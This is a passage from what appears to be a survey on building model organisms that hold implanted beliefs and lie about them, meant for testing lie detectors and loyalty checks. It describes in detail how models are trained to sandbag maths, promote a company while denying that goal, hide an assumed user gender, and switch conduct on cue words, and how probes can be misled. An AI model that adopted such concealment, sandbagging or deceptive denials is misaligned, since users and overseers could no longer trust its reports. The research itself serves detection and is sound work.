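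In a belief-relative check, if P is not prominent enough, the model may leave a valve shut because it didn't consider P, and the check will report disloyalty. If P is too prominent, a decoder can find it even if the decoder is bad at reading beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one, partly because the documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary text. Experimenters can tell the document writer to treat P as unremarkable, and keep the tag and web text unless the model fails to use P in practice decisions.

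SDF can also make a model less competent. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b could trail off into random tokens or unrelated text, while Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures. A model damaged this way will make some bad choices unrelated to its belief or its motives.

### A matched set of three models

Training a single model to believe P isn't enough to tell whether the belief caused its behaviour, because the training also changes other things. It is better to train three copies of the same model, one on documents in which P is true, one on documents in which P is false, and one on neutral documents in the same style. The neutral documents could be reports on Tarvold's history, prices and staff that give no evidence about safety either way.

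The table uses illustrative beliefs and two sets of payoffs. The first decision uses the payoffs from the earlier valve example, where a loyal system opens the valve only if it believes the probability that the valve is safe is above 0.8. In the second, opening is worth +30 if the valve is safe and −20 if it is not, and waiting is still worth 0, so the threshold falls to 0.4.

| Training documents | Belief that the valve is safe | Best action, threshold 0.8 | Best action, threshold 0.4 |
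|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | open | open |
| Neutral | 0.60 | wait | open |
| Not-P | 0.05 | wait | wait |

The neutral and not-P models should act alike on the first decision, so that decision alone could not show that the not-P documents had worked. Each model has a different pattern of choices across the two decisions.

The three sets of documents should differ as little as possible except in what they imply about P. When Højmark and colleagues set two authorities' preferences against each other, they matched the numbers of documents and tokens, the tone, the variety of document types, and the length and structure of the universe contexts. They acknowledge that the sets could still differ in ways they didn't notice. Experimenters could reduce this risk by having a language model turn each P document into a not-P version with as few changes as possible.

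The neutral model helps reveal effects that the other two share. In the promise-keeping experiment by Højmark and colleagues, training an early checkpoint on either set of documents made it break its promise much less often. The team suspects that the documents made honesty more salient, whichever side they described the grader as taking. Comparing the two trained copies only with each other would have missed this shift. A comparison with the original model reveals it, but can't establish whether the documents' subject or the extra training was the cause.

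*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used a control model trained on ordinary web text, replacing each synthetic document with a passage of the same length. This controls for the amount of training but not for the subject or style of the documents. Neutral Tarvold documents control for all three. A model trained on them also gives a fairer estimate of ordinary incompetence than an unmodified model does, because it has suffered damage similar to that of the model with the implanted belief.

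Even when the documents are matched, the model can draw further conclusions from them. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents stating that EU law preferred a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns that Tarvold valves are safe might conclude that the operator wants them open. It would then open them partly because of a belief about the operator that the check didn't measure. To prevent this, all three universe contexts should describe what the operator wants in the same way.

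### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every proposition. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) describes prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a model once and then takes the proposition from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger wrote documents about many facts and preceded each document with a prompt that contained its fact in a tag. The model learned to continue the prompt with text written as if the tagged fact were true. At test time, they put a new fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary assistant.

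They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that a fact was false. They also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag, or a tag containing an irrelevant fact, so that the model would learn to ignore the tag when it was irrelevant to the question.

The method used 200 to 500 documents per training fact, whereas the ordinary SDF models that Sutradhar and Roger trained for comparison used 10,000 each. Whether the method uses fewer documents overall depends on how many propositions the experimenters want to test. The main run used about 497,000 documents on 1,025 facts, about as many as 50 ordinary runs would use, but after that a new proposition needs no more documents.

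A response counted as showing belief if it used the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the original model showed belief in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In work based on Qwen3-8B, the method came close to ordinary SDF on questions about a fact's consequences, except for events after the model's training data ended.

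The belief was weaker than one implanted with ordinary SDF when questions assumed the true fact, in every category of fact, and when a user twice told the model it was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the implanted fact without mentioning the tag. This helped the model resist the user's objections, but it still did worse than ordinary SDF. They warn that this training may only have taught the model not to mention the fact's source.

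Prompt-conditioned SDF would let experimenters build the matched set from a single model by changing one line of the prompt. The three versions would have identical weights, so any difference between them would have to come from that line. But because the prompt would contain the proposition when the model acts, a decoder might recover it from there without reading a belief. When Sutradhar and Roger tried to change whether small models thought they were being tested, the tag did not clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary prompt. The method is therefore better suited to trying out many propositions and payoffs than to the main test.

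### Grafting the belief from an earlier checkpoint

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model, and then train it to be an assistant. SDF usually comes after both stages, so it can disturb what the assistant training taught. To avoid this, Nutter and colleagues proposed grafting, which trains the base model on the synthetic documents and adds the resulting change in its weights to the assistant:

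grafted model = assistant + (base model after the documents − base model before them)

They tested the method with five false claims on Qwen3-14B. The table also includes an ordinary SDF model from earlier in its training, when its belief was about as strong as the grafted model's. All figures are out of 100.

| | Unmodified | Ordinary SDF | Ordinary SDF, stopped early | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
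| Belief in the false claims | 9.8 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| General ability and tool use | 78.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Separation of real from made-up things | 87.3 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| Firmness of preferences | 65.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

The separation score is the average probability the model gives that real people, companies and products are real, minus the average it gives for made-up ones. Firmness is 0 if the model's choices between pairs of items are 50/50 and 100 if they are certain. Grafting implanted the claims somewhat less strongly than full SDF, but it did much less damage when the two were compared at a similar strength of belief.

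The damage to unrelated beliefs can be large. In a separate experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to have various hidden behaviours, using documents unrelated to Harry Potter. The probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% before training to 55% after ordinary SDF and to 25% after grafting. This matters for a belief-relative check because an action's expected value can depend on many beliefs besides P. If the training also changes what the model believes about alarms or pressure gauges, experimenters no longer know which beliefs they are scoring its actions against.

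The tag that Slocum and colleagues recommend also limits this damage. When Nutter and colleagues added it to ordinary SDF, the model's average probability that made-up things were real fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. With grafting, it fell from 23.2% to 9.7%. Grafting still did better, but the tag alone achieved much of the improvement. In both cases, the model also showed the behaviour in the documents less strongly.

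Grafting itself can weaken behaviour. On Llama 3.3 70B, grafted models were slightly more convinced than ordinary SDF models that the invented things in the documents were real (97.8% against 94.8%). But they scored 42.5 out of 100 for displaying the behaviour the documents described, compared with 74.6 for ordinary SDF models and 27.2 for the unmodified model. Those documents were about how a model behaves, so a belief about valves may not show the same pattern. If it did, a loyal model could believe a valve was safe and still fail to open it, and the check would wrongly count this against it.

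Nutter and colleagues also compared grafting with the process it imitates. They trained a base model on the documents and then put it through a small version of assistant training. That model believed in the invented things from the documents and was almost as good as a control model at recognizing that other things were made up. The grafted model was noticeably worse at this, though better than a model trained with ordinary SDF. Grafting also requires the base model, which OpenAI has not released for gpt-oss.

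## Training conduct that contradicts the belief

To test the check, experimenters need both actions that agree with the implanted belief and actions that contradict it. They usually get the second kind by training the model further. For example, if a model believes that Tarvold valves are safe, experimenters might train it to leave the valves shut when opening them would benefit the operator.

The loyal and disloyal actions should occur in circumstances as similar as possible. If every disloyal action came from a finetuned model and every loyal one from the original, a detector could classify every action correctly just by recognizing the effects of finetuning. It could do the same with any other consistent difference between the two groups, such as the topic of the question or the length of the answer.

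Most of the models that researchers have built for this purpose contradict their beliefs in words, by denying something they believe.

### Distilling a prompt into the model

Cooney and colleagues used prompt distillation, in which experimenters instruct a model to behave in a certain way, record what it does, and then train it to do the same without the instructions. Their recipe has five steps:

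1. Describe the behaviour. The team writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. It covers the hidden behaviour, when it should appear and how the model should respond if someone asks about it.
2. Generate questions. Claude 4.7 Opus writes about 2,000 questions. Some call for the behaviour, and others are borderline cases that clarify when it should appear. The team adds ordinary trivia questions to limit damage to the model's general conduct.
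3. Collect responses. The original model answers all the questions with the system prompt in place.
4. Edit them. A teacher model, GPT-5.5, makes small changes so that the responses fit the intended behaviour more consistently.
5. Remove the prompt and finetune. The model trains on the edited responses, including the reasoning, without the system prompt.

Prompt distillation teaches the belief and the conduct together, so experimenters have to look for the belief in a model that has already learned to hide it. Training on synthetic documents implants only the belief, which experimenters can confirm before they train any conduct.

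The team started from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Many earlier model organisms used Llama 3.3 70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably. Without any special training, Llama confessed to each of four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of the questions about it, while the Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If a model confesses to behaviours it doesn't have, its confessions and denials are weak evidence of what it believes.

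| Organism | Hidden behaviour, which the model denies when asked |
|---|---|
| Gender Secret (female) | Assumes that the user is female and tailors its answers |
| Gender Secret (male) | Assumes that the user is male and tailors its answers |
| Maths Sandbagger | Gets maths questions wrong on purpose if they are in English |
| Animal Welfare | Dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering |
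| Contextual Optimism | Gives only praise to users who appear to be researchers at Anthropic |
| Hallucinates Citations | Invents academic references when answering questions about AI safety |
| Self Promotion | Subtly presents itself as better than other AI models |

The last four behaviours are adapted from AuditBench, a benchmark for auditing methods. Seven behaviours on two base models would make 14 organisms, but one AuditBench variant did not lie consistently enough on Qwen 3.5 27B, which left 13.

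Only the two Gender Secret types have a hidden belief about the world outside the model. The other five concern the model's own habits, so a test that uses them depends on how accurate the model's beliefs about itself are.

### The Gender Secret model

In the system prompt for the female version, Cooney and colleagues told the model that the user was female. They told it to reason about her gender whenever relevant and to tailor its answers accordingly, without mentioning her gender. If she asked, the model was to reason that it knew her gender but that its policy was to deny knowing.

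After distillation, a user asked the model to translate a short account of a trip to a bakery into French. The French wording depends on the speaker's gender. The model reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When a user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it again reasoned that it knew the user was female, but replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

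The translation agrees with the belief, but the denial contradicts it. The denial was arguably accurate, since nothing in the second conversation revealed the user's gender. However, the model believed it knew the user's gender, so it was still saying something it believed to be false.

To get matched honest statements, the team asked 80 control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age or hair colour, alongside 78 questions about gender. An honest "I don't know your age" is almost the same sentence as the lie. But the two groups differ in topic, so a detector that reacted to any mention of gender could still tell them apart.

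The design comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They finetuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. They also added examples in which the model refused to reveal what it knew. The training data never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it. In the version by Cooney and colleagues, the training responses include reasoning that states the gender. This makes the belief easier to see, but the model may have learned only to recite it.

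Cywiński and colleagues also mixed in ten times as many unrelated chat examples as examples that conveyed the secret. A small, narrow training set can leave artificial traces in a model's activations, which would make decoders that read activations look better than they are.

### Switching the conduct with a cue

A backdoored model organism behaves one way when its input contains a particular cue and another way when it doesn't. Loyal and disloyal actions then come from the same weights, so a detector can't separate them by recognizing finetuning. For the labels to be right, the cue has to change the model's conduct without changing its belief.

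The Maths Sandbagger has a cue of this kind, the language of the question. It does its best in every language except English, in which it works out the answer and then looks for the most plausible mistake to make instead, unless the sum is very simple. In the system prompt, Cooney and colleagues also told the model to deny underperforming if a user asks about it in English, but to treat a user who asks in Spanish as trustworthy and admit it.

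Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version of the design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and finetuned eight base models on each set separately, making 96 quirky models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, for example, a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, so 25 + 31 = 66. In Bob's geography, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The team chose these rules because they wanted somewhat plausible mistakes rather than random errors.

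Some evidence suggests that the models still had the right answers available in Bob's contexts. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the correct answers to the hardest questions, the AUROC was 0.862 with Bob in the prompt and 0.867 with Alice. But a probe can find information that a model isn't using, so this doesn't establish that the model believed the correct answer while giving Bob's. During the conduct training, the models also had trouble learning Bob's mistakes on two datasets, one about capital cities and one about who wrote which books.

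### Keeping the statement and switching the goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted the same denial to be a lie in one context and true in another. They trained an organism on Qwen 3.6 27B to promote Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out GPUs, the chips used to run AI models. The last line of the system prompt identifies the user as either an enterprise customer or a free one. The model should steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs while denying that it has this goal, and should treat free users as the original model would.

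They used a different form of prompt distillation. The teacher was the original model with a fuller system prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's probability for each possible next token throughout its reasoning and answer. For enterprise customers, only the teacher's prompt contained the hidden goal, so training had to put the goal into the student's weights. For free users, the two prompts were identical, which kept the student close to its original behaviour.

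About 70% of the training examples were questions about GPUs. The rest were split equally between interrogations about the goal, conversations containing a password that makes the model reveal it, and other questions about machine learning. The team then tested the model on new questions:

| Behaviour | Enterprise customers | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs when asked about GPUs | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
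| Denies the goal when interrogated | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| Reveals the goal when given the password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Promotes Bird Labs on other questions | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

The quirky models give different answers to similar questions, whereas this one gives the same denial to both kinds of customer, so a detector that uses only the question and the answer can't succeed. A detector could still succeed just by picking up the word "enterprise", which accompanies every lie. To rule this out, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared denials made to the same kind of customer. Some were about Bird Labs, and others were truthful denials of hidden goals that other organisms have.

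The labels apply only to the denials, not to the recommendations. In the teacher's prompt, the team described Bird Labs as fast to set up and competitively priced, so the model may believe the company suits the customer well. If so, recommending it would not contradict the model's belief. To test a belief-relative check on the recommendations, experimenters would first have to implant the belief that a rival company is better for the customer.

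### When the cue changes the belief

Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer wrongly after a cue might know that its answer is false, but might instead have learned that the cue changes which answer is right. The wording of the questions leaves some of the quirky models open to this second reading. Several sets include questions about whether Bob *thinks* that a city is in the northern hemisphere, or that a certain writer is the author of a book. A model that answers yes may be accurately reporting Bob's opinion rather than saying something false.

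In the Bird Labs organism, the cue is meant to have this effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona might be said to believe it has no hidden goal. In an organism whose belief is supposed to stay fixed, the same effect would make the labels wrong. Suppose experimenters train a model to leave Tarvold valves shut during the night shift, and it comes to believe the valves are unsafe at night. Leaving them shut would then be the right action given its belief, so a check would be correct to pass the model, but the experimenters would count the pass as an error.

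Training can also change what the model believes its principal wants. In their prompts, Cooney and colleagues mostly described concealment as the model's policy, and some of the trained models seem to think they are following orders. In one denial that Hollinsworth and colleagues published, the Hallucinates Citations model reasoned that "the context strictly requires me to deny this behavior", although the published conversation contains no such instruction. The model knows its denial is false, but if its principal is the developer, it may believe it is doing what its principal wants.

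The Animal Welfare model is a better example of disloyalty. Its system prompt gave it an objective of its own and a reason to hide that objective from users, who would leave if they found out. Cooney and colleagues accept that all their model organisms probably still resemble models following a prompt, and that lying which arose another way might look different inside the model.

### When the conduct is only a reflex

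The training may also produce the conduct without any belief behind it. Smith and colleagues compare this with animal behaviour. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, and have no idea what its owner thinks. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit.

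Smith and colleagues apply the same distinction to a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Because the training was so narrow, they think the model more likely acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities than planned to deceive the monitor.

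Finetuning on examples rewards the right output whatever produces it, so this doubt applies to many organisms. Cooney and colleagues surveyed earlier organisms and found three families whose creators had tested only whether the behaviour appeared. The creators of one family, whose models underperform unless given a password, wrote that the models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming deliberately. In another family, the models underperform when they see certain phrases. To rule out memorization, their creators tested them on phrases that were not in the training data. But these were related in meaning to the training phrases, so the models could have learned a reflex that covers the whole group.

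The reasoning that Cooney and colleagues trained into their organisms doesn't establish what the models believe, because a model can learn to write "I know the user is female" as part of the trained behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Maths Sandbagger, which tends to reason that it is *trained* to underperform, whereas the Gender Secret model reasons that it *knows* the user's gender. Their probe was poor at detecting the Maths Sandbagger's denials (AUROC 0.63) but much better when the conversation already contained one of its deliberate mistakes (0.93). They take this as evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until it sees an example. However, the honest denials in that comparison followed answers on other subjects, so the probe may have been partly detecting the mistake itself.

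### Applying this to the valve

In the valve example, experimenters could train four models, two that believe Tarvold valves are safe and two that believe they are unsafe. In each pair, one model would be disloyal to the operator on the night shift and the other on the day shift. Given the payoffs used earlier, a model acting in the operator's interest would open the valve if it believed the valve was safe and wait if it believed the valve was unsafe.

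| Belief about the valve | Disloyal shift | Action by day | Action at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | night | open (loyal) | wait (disloyal) |
| Safe | day | wait (disloyal) | open (loyal) |
| Unsafe | night | wait (loyal) | open (disloyal) |
| Unsafe | day | open (disloyal) | wait (loyal) |

Half the actions on each shift are disloyal, as are half of all openings and half of all waits. The verdict can't be determined even from the shift and the action together, because a model that believes the valve is safe and is disloyal at night behaves exactly like one that believes it is unsafe and is disloyal by day. A check has to use the belief to get more than half of the verdicts right.

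If the experimenters trained these actions directly, each model could learn a rule such as "open by day, wait at night" that doesn't depend on its implanted belief. To avoid this, they could train the disloyalty on decisions about pumps, alarms and suppliers, where facts in the prompt determine which action is worse for the operator, and use Tarvold valves only in the test. If one model then waited on the night shift and another opened the valve, in line with their different implanted beliefs, a fixed rule about valves could not explain the difference. The extra training might still weaken the implanted belief or tie it to one shift, so the experimenters would have to confirm the belief again afterwards on both shifts.

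## Confirming the belief before testing a decoder

Before testing a decoder on the Tarvold models, experimenters need evidence that doesn't come from the decoder that each model believes what its documents implied. Without that evidence, they can't tell a belief that the decoder missed from one that never formed.

### Behaviour, internal signs and training history

Cooney and colleagues sort the possible evidence into three kinds:

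- Behaviour: the model states the belief in its answer or chain of thought, or acts in a way that depends on it.
- Internal signs: researchers find traces of the belief in the model's activations. One tool for this is an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Training history: the belief follows from what experimenters gave the model to learn, in its training data or its prompt.

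They don't claim that any one method is enough by itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues set a lower bar, and accept any one of the three grounds mentioned earlier:

| Ground | What it requires | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the context | The text before the model's reply clearly supports the statement, as when a tool's output states it | Training history, which here includes the prompt |
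| Neutral questioning | The model denies the statement under some pressure, but affirms it after the smallest change that removes the pressure | Behaviour |
| Training that required the belief | The model predicts its training text well, and could not do so without absorbing the statement as true | Training history |

This list includes no internal signs of belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues were testing probes that read activations, so labels based on activations would have made their test partly circular.

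It is hard to tell from a model's training whether it holds an implanted belief. A model could predict the Tarvold documents well by learning that documents about Tarvold describe the valves as safe, without accepting that the valves are safe. Smith and colleagues argue that experimenters have to look for the belief with much the same methods they would use on an unmodified model.

Neutral questioning is easier to carry out. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that favoured another answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a statement against the model's belief. This assumes that the hint changed the answer but not the belief, but a model that trusts a hint, such as an answer key, might sincerely change its mind.

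The method also needs a model that answers questions about itself more reliably than Llama 3.3 70B does. When Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama, it answered that it had a hidden objective but no secret objective. A version with a real hidden objective gave the same two answers.

Experimenters sometimes write the start of a reply for the model to continue. Cooney and colleagues think an opening such as "The answer is" probably doesn't change the model's belief, but one that contains part of the answer could create the belief the experimenter is trying to measure.

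### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues measured how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. One of their false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested three properties, which they call belief depth:

- Generality: does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? The team asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.
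- Robustness: does the belief survive a challenge? The team told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- Similarity to genuine knowledge: do the model's activations treat the fact as true? The team trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claim and to the true claim it replaced. The implant succeeded if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original one as false.

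They compared SDF with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which directly edits the weights associated with a fact. The table summarizes the results for facts that don't contradict basic knowledge.

| Test | SDF | Prompt | Direct weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
| Keeps the belief when challenged | Usually | Often not | Often not |
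| Truth probe accepts the fact | Usually | Usually | Much less often |

The prompted models show that passing the generality test and an ordinary truth probe is not enough.

SDF did worse at implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. That law affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, but the model still identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that relied on it.

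The team also tried a stricter probe, using 20 false facts and 20 true ones that they implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, and 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

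Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe's ability to tell an implanted fact from ordinary knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. Their probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement sounded, perhaps because the synthetic documents used words that express surprise. A probe's success at separating the two is therefore a weak reason to reject a model organism, but a better reason to worry that a decoder could succeed by recognizing synthetic material.

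The team had Qwen3-32B reason for longer about six implanted facts, up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions, and the belief rates barely changed.

Refusals can distort belief scores. The finetuned model declined to answer about 20% of open questions about events after its training data ended, and the unmodified model declined about 50%. The team scored only the answers the models gave. Experimenters should report refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer may have no belief either way.

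Sutradhar and Roger looked for internal signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while a model processed an answer that relied on a false fact. These words were prominent in the original model when its prompt contained the false fact, but not in an SDF model trained on that fact or in the model trained to believe whatever fact its prompt contained. This removes one reason to doubt that the trained models believe the fact, but a model that treated the fact as part of a story might not represent it as false either.

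Sutradhar and Roger also warn that rewarding a model for passing a belief test makes the test less trustworthy. Experimenters create a milder form of this problem when they keep revising their documents until a model passes, so they should save some unused questions for the final check.

### Beliefs that do not carry over to behaviour

Jose and Stastny adapted these tests for their reward-hacking model, which became more misaligned despite its implanted belief. The model had expressed the belief more than the original model did on all 11 evaluations, including two in which it judged its own attempts at cheating. Putting a similar message in the prompt during the cheating training largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Implanting the belief beforehand didn't have the same effect, even though the model appeared to accept it.

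Belief-depth tests assess a model at one point in time, but this failure appeared only after further training. Training a model to act disloyally also happens after the belief is implanted, so passing the tests before that training doesn't guarantee that the belief will still guide the model afterward.

In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers finetuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions, but their behaviour on practical tasks did not. This gap appeared without any later training. Training on conversations in which a speaker stated liberal or conservative views carried over to a practical task more readily.

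Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that SDF models used implanted facts in practical tasks. The difference may come from how closely each fact was tied to an action. The usual baking temperature determines what number to put in an oven's code, whereas facts about factory farming leave more room for disagreement about what to do. The valve example resembles the oven case because the payoffs determine the best action for each belief. Experimenters should still confirm the belief with decisions as well as questions. With the payoffs used earlier, the three matched models should show different patterns of choices at the 0.8 and 0.4 thresholds. If they all choose alike, the belief isn't affecting their decisions.

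### Reflexes, role-play and prompts that change beliefs

Smith and colleagues contrast the reflexes described earlier with a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the player expects an opponent to believe as a result. They suggest telling the two apart by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it would if it depended on a belief. Resistance to challenge can't distinguish them alone, because a reflex may be just as hard to change as a belief. For the valves, experimenters could add an inspection report showing that one valve has a cracked seal. A loyal model that opens Tarvold valves because it believes they are safe should leave that one shut, whereas a model with a reflex to open anything made by Tarvold would open it.

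Role-play is harder to rule out. In one scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the facility was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation, and if it was only writing a character's lines, it wasn't lying.

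For more evidence, the team asked four models whether they would expect to see prompts like MASK's in real use. Three found most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. When the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The team acknowledges that such questions may raise a suspicion that the model didn't have before.

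A more direct test is to tell the model that it can stop role-playing, then ask it about itself. After MASK prompts, this almost always led Gemini to give its real identity. Telling Gemini that it was Qwen had a more lasting effect, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not. A small change of wording can therefore determine whether a later statement contradicts the model's belief or expresses it.

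Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured the difference between playing a character and sharing its beliefs. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and collected claims that each character would have accepted but that are now known to be false. One such claim was that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They compared three kinds of training:

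- Role-play training: 300 questions with answers in the character's voice.
- Character training: a longer process that starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and also trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character.
- Training on narrow harmful examples that makes a model misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. These models had no historical character, so the team tested them on other false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities.

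The probe column shows how far the false claims moved from the average score of false statements (0) towards that of true ones (1). All figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift on truth probe | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

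After role-play training, the models identified themselves as the character in 98.4% of answers but rarely defended the character's false claims, so a model can play a character almost perfectly while showing little sign of belief. The behavioural and internal evidence also conflicted. Character training made models defend their claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but it shifted the probe less than half as much. This may be partly because the sets of claims were different.

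Role-play also affected the models internally. The probes consistently gave higher scores to false claims the character would have believed than to false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. An experimenter who compared only these two groups might mistake role-play for belief. The useful comparison is with true statements, which still scored much higher.

### What existing model organisms appear to believe

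Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights, and compared the evidence of belief that their creators had offered.

| Family | Trained behaviour | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Underperforms unless given a password | Only that the behaviour appears |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitates a weaker model unless given a password | Only that the behaviour appears |
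| AuditBench | Has one of 14 hidden behaviours and denies it | Only that the behaviour appears |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | The word is not in the training data, but the hints identify it |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction but denies being able to decode it | The model follows instructions that the training data never spelled out |
| Soft-Trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains certain phrases | The test phrases were not in the training data |
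| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender but denies knowing it | Answers to new questions fit the gender |

They judged all of this evidence too weak for testing whether a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs. The Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Soft-Trigger models could have learned to link inputs to outputs without holding any belief. Gender Secret had the best evidence, because its creators tested the belief on questions that didn't mention gender.

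To test their own organisms, Cooney and colleagues wrote questions unlike those in the training data. For Gender Secret, these included translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. For the Maths Sandbagger, they included a maths problem disguised in words as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

| Organism | Result on the new questions |
|---|---|
| Gender Secret, Qwen 3.6 27B | Assumed the trained gender in 78% of cases |
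| Gender Secret, Qwen 3.5 27B | Assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases |
| Earlier Gender Secret (male) | Assumed the trained gender in 49% of cases |
| Earlier Gender Secret (female) | Assumed the wrong gender in 23% of cases |
| Maths Sandbagger, average of both Qwen models | Reasoned about underperforming in 94% of cases |

Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't score 100%, since many of the questions have acceptable answers that don't use the user's gender. The comparison with the earlier organisms is also uneven, because the Qwen figures count assumptions that appeared only in the model's reasoning, and the earlier organisms produced no reasoning.

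A matched control would make these percentages easier to interpret. In French, for example, the masculine form is the usual default, so a model with no belief about the user's gender would often seem to assume the user is a man. Suppose the P model relies on the valves being safe in 78 of 100 new tasks. This is strong evidence that it holds the implanted belief if the neutral model does the same in 20 tasks, but weak evidence if the neutral model does so in 70.

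The Maths Sandbagger's 94% measures what the model reasons about while doing maths, but the model lies in a different setting, when someone asks whether it underperforms. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it says it, and the maths questions don't test this. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggested that this organism may not believe it has the goal until it sees an example, and the high score is compatible with that doubt.

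### Why verified organisms may be easier to read

If a model denies a belief, experimenters have to show that it holds the belief before they can call the denial a lie. Showing this is itself a form of lie detection, so, as Cooney and colleagues point out, experimenters can only use model organisms whose lies they can already detect in at least some setting. This excludes the lies that are hardest to detect from the test.

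Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its chain of thought reveals the contrary belief in 60 of them. A probe catches 48 of those 60 verified lies and 12 of the other 40. Testing the probe only on the verified lies would overstate its detection rate, giving 80% when the rate across all the lies is 60%. The size of this bias depends on whether lies that one method can detect are also easier for other methods to detect, which Cooney and colleagues leave open.

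Experimenters can verify the belief through a channel that the decoder can't read. Cooney and colleagues used the chain of thought, and discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The model's visible answer still didn't reveal the belief, so a detector that used only the answer gained no direct advantage. For a probe, experimenters should also delete the reasoning and rerun the model on the remaining text, because activations at the answer can carry information from the reasoning.

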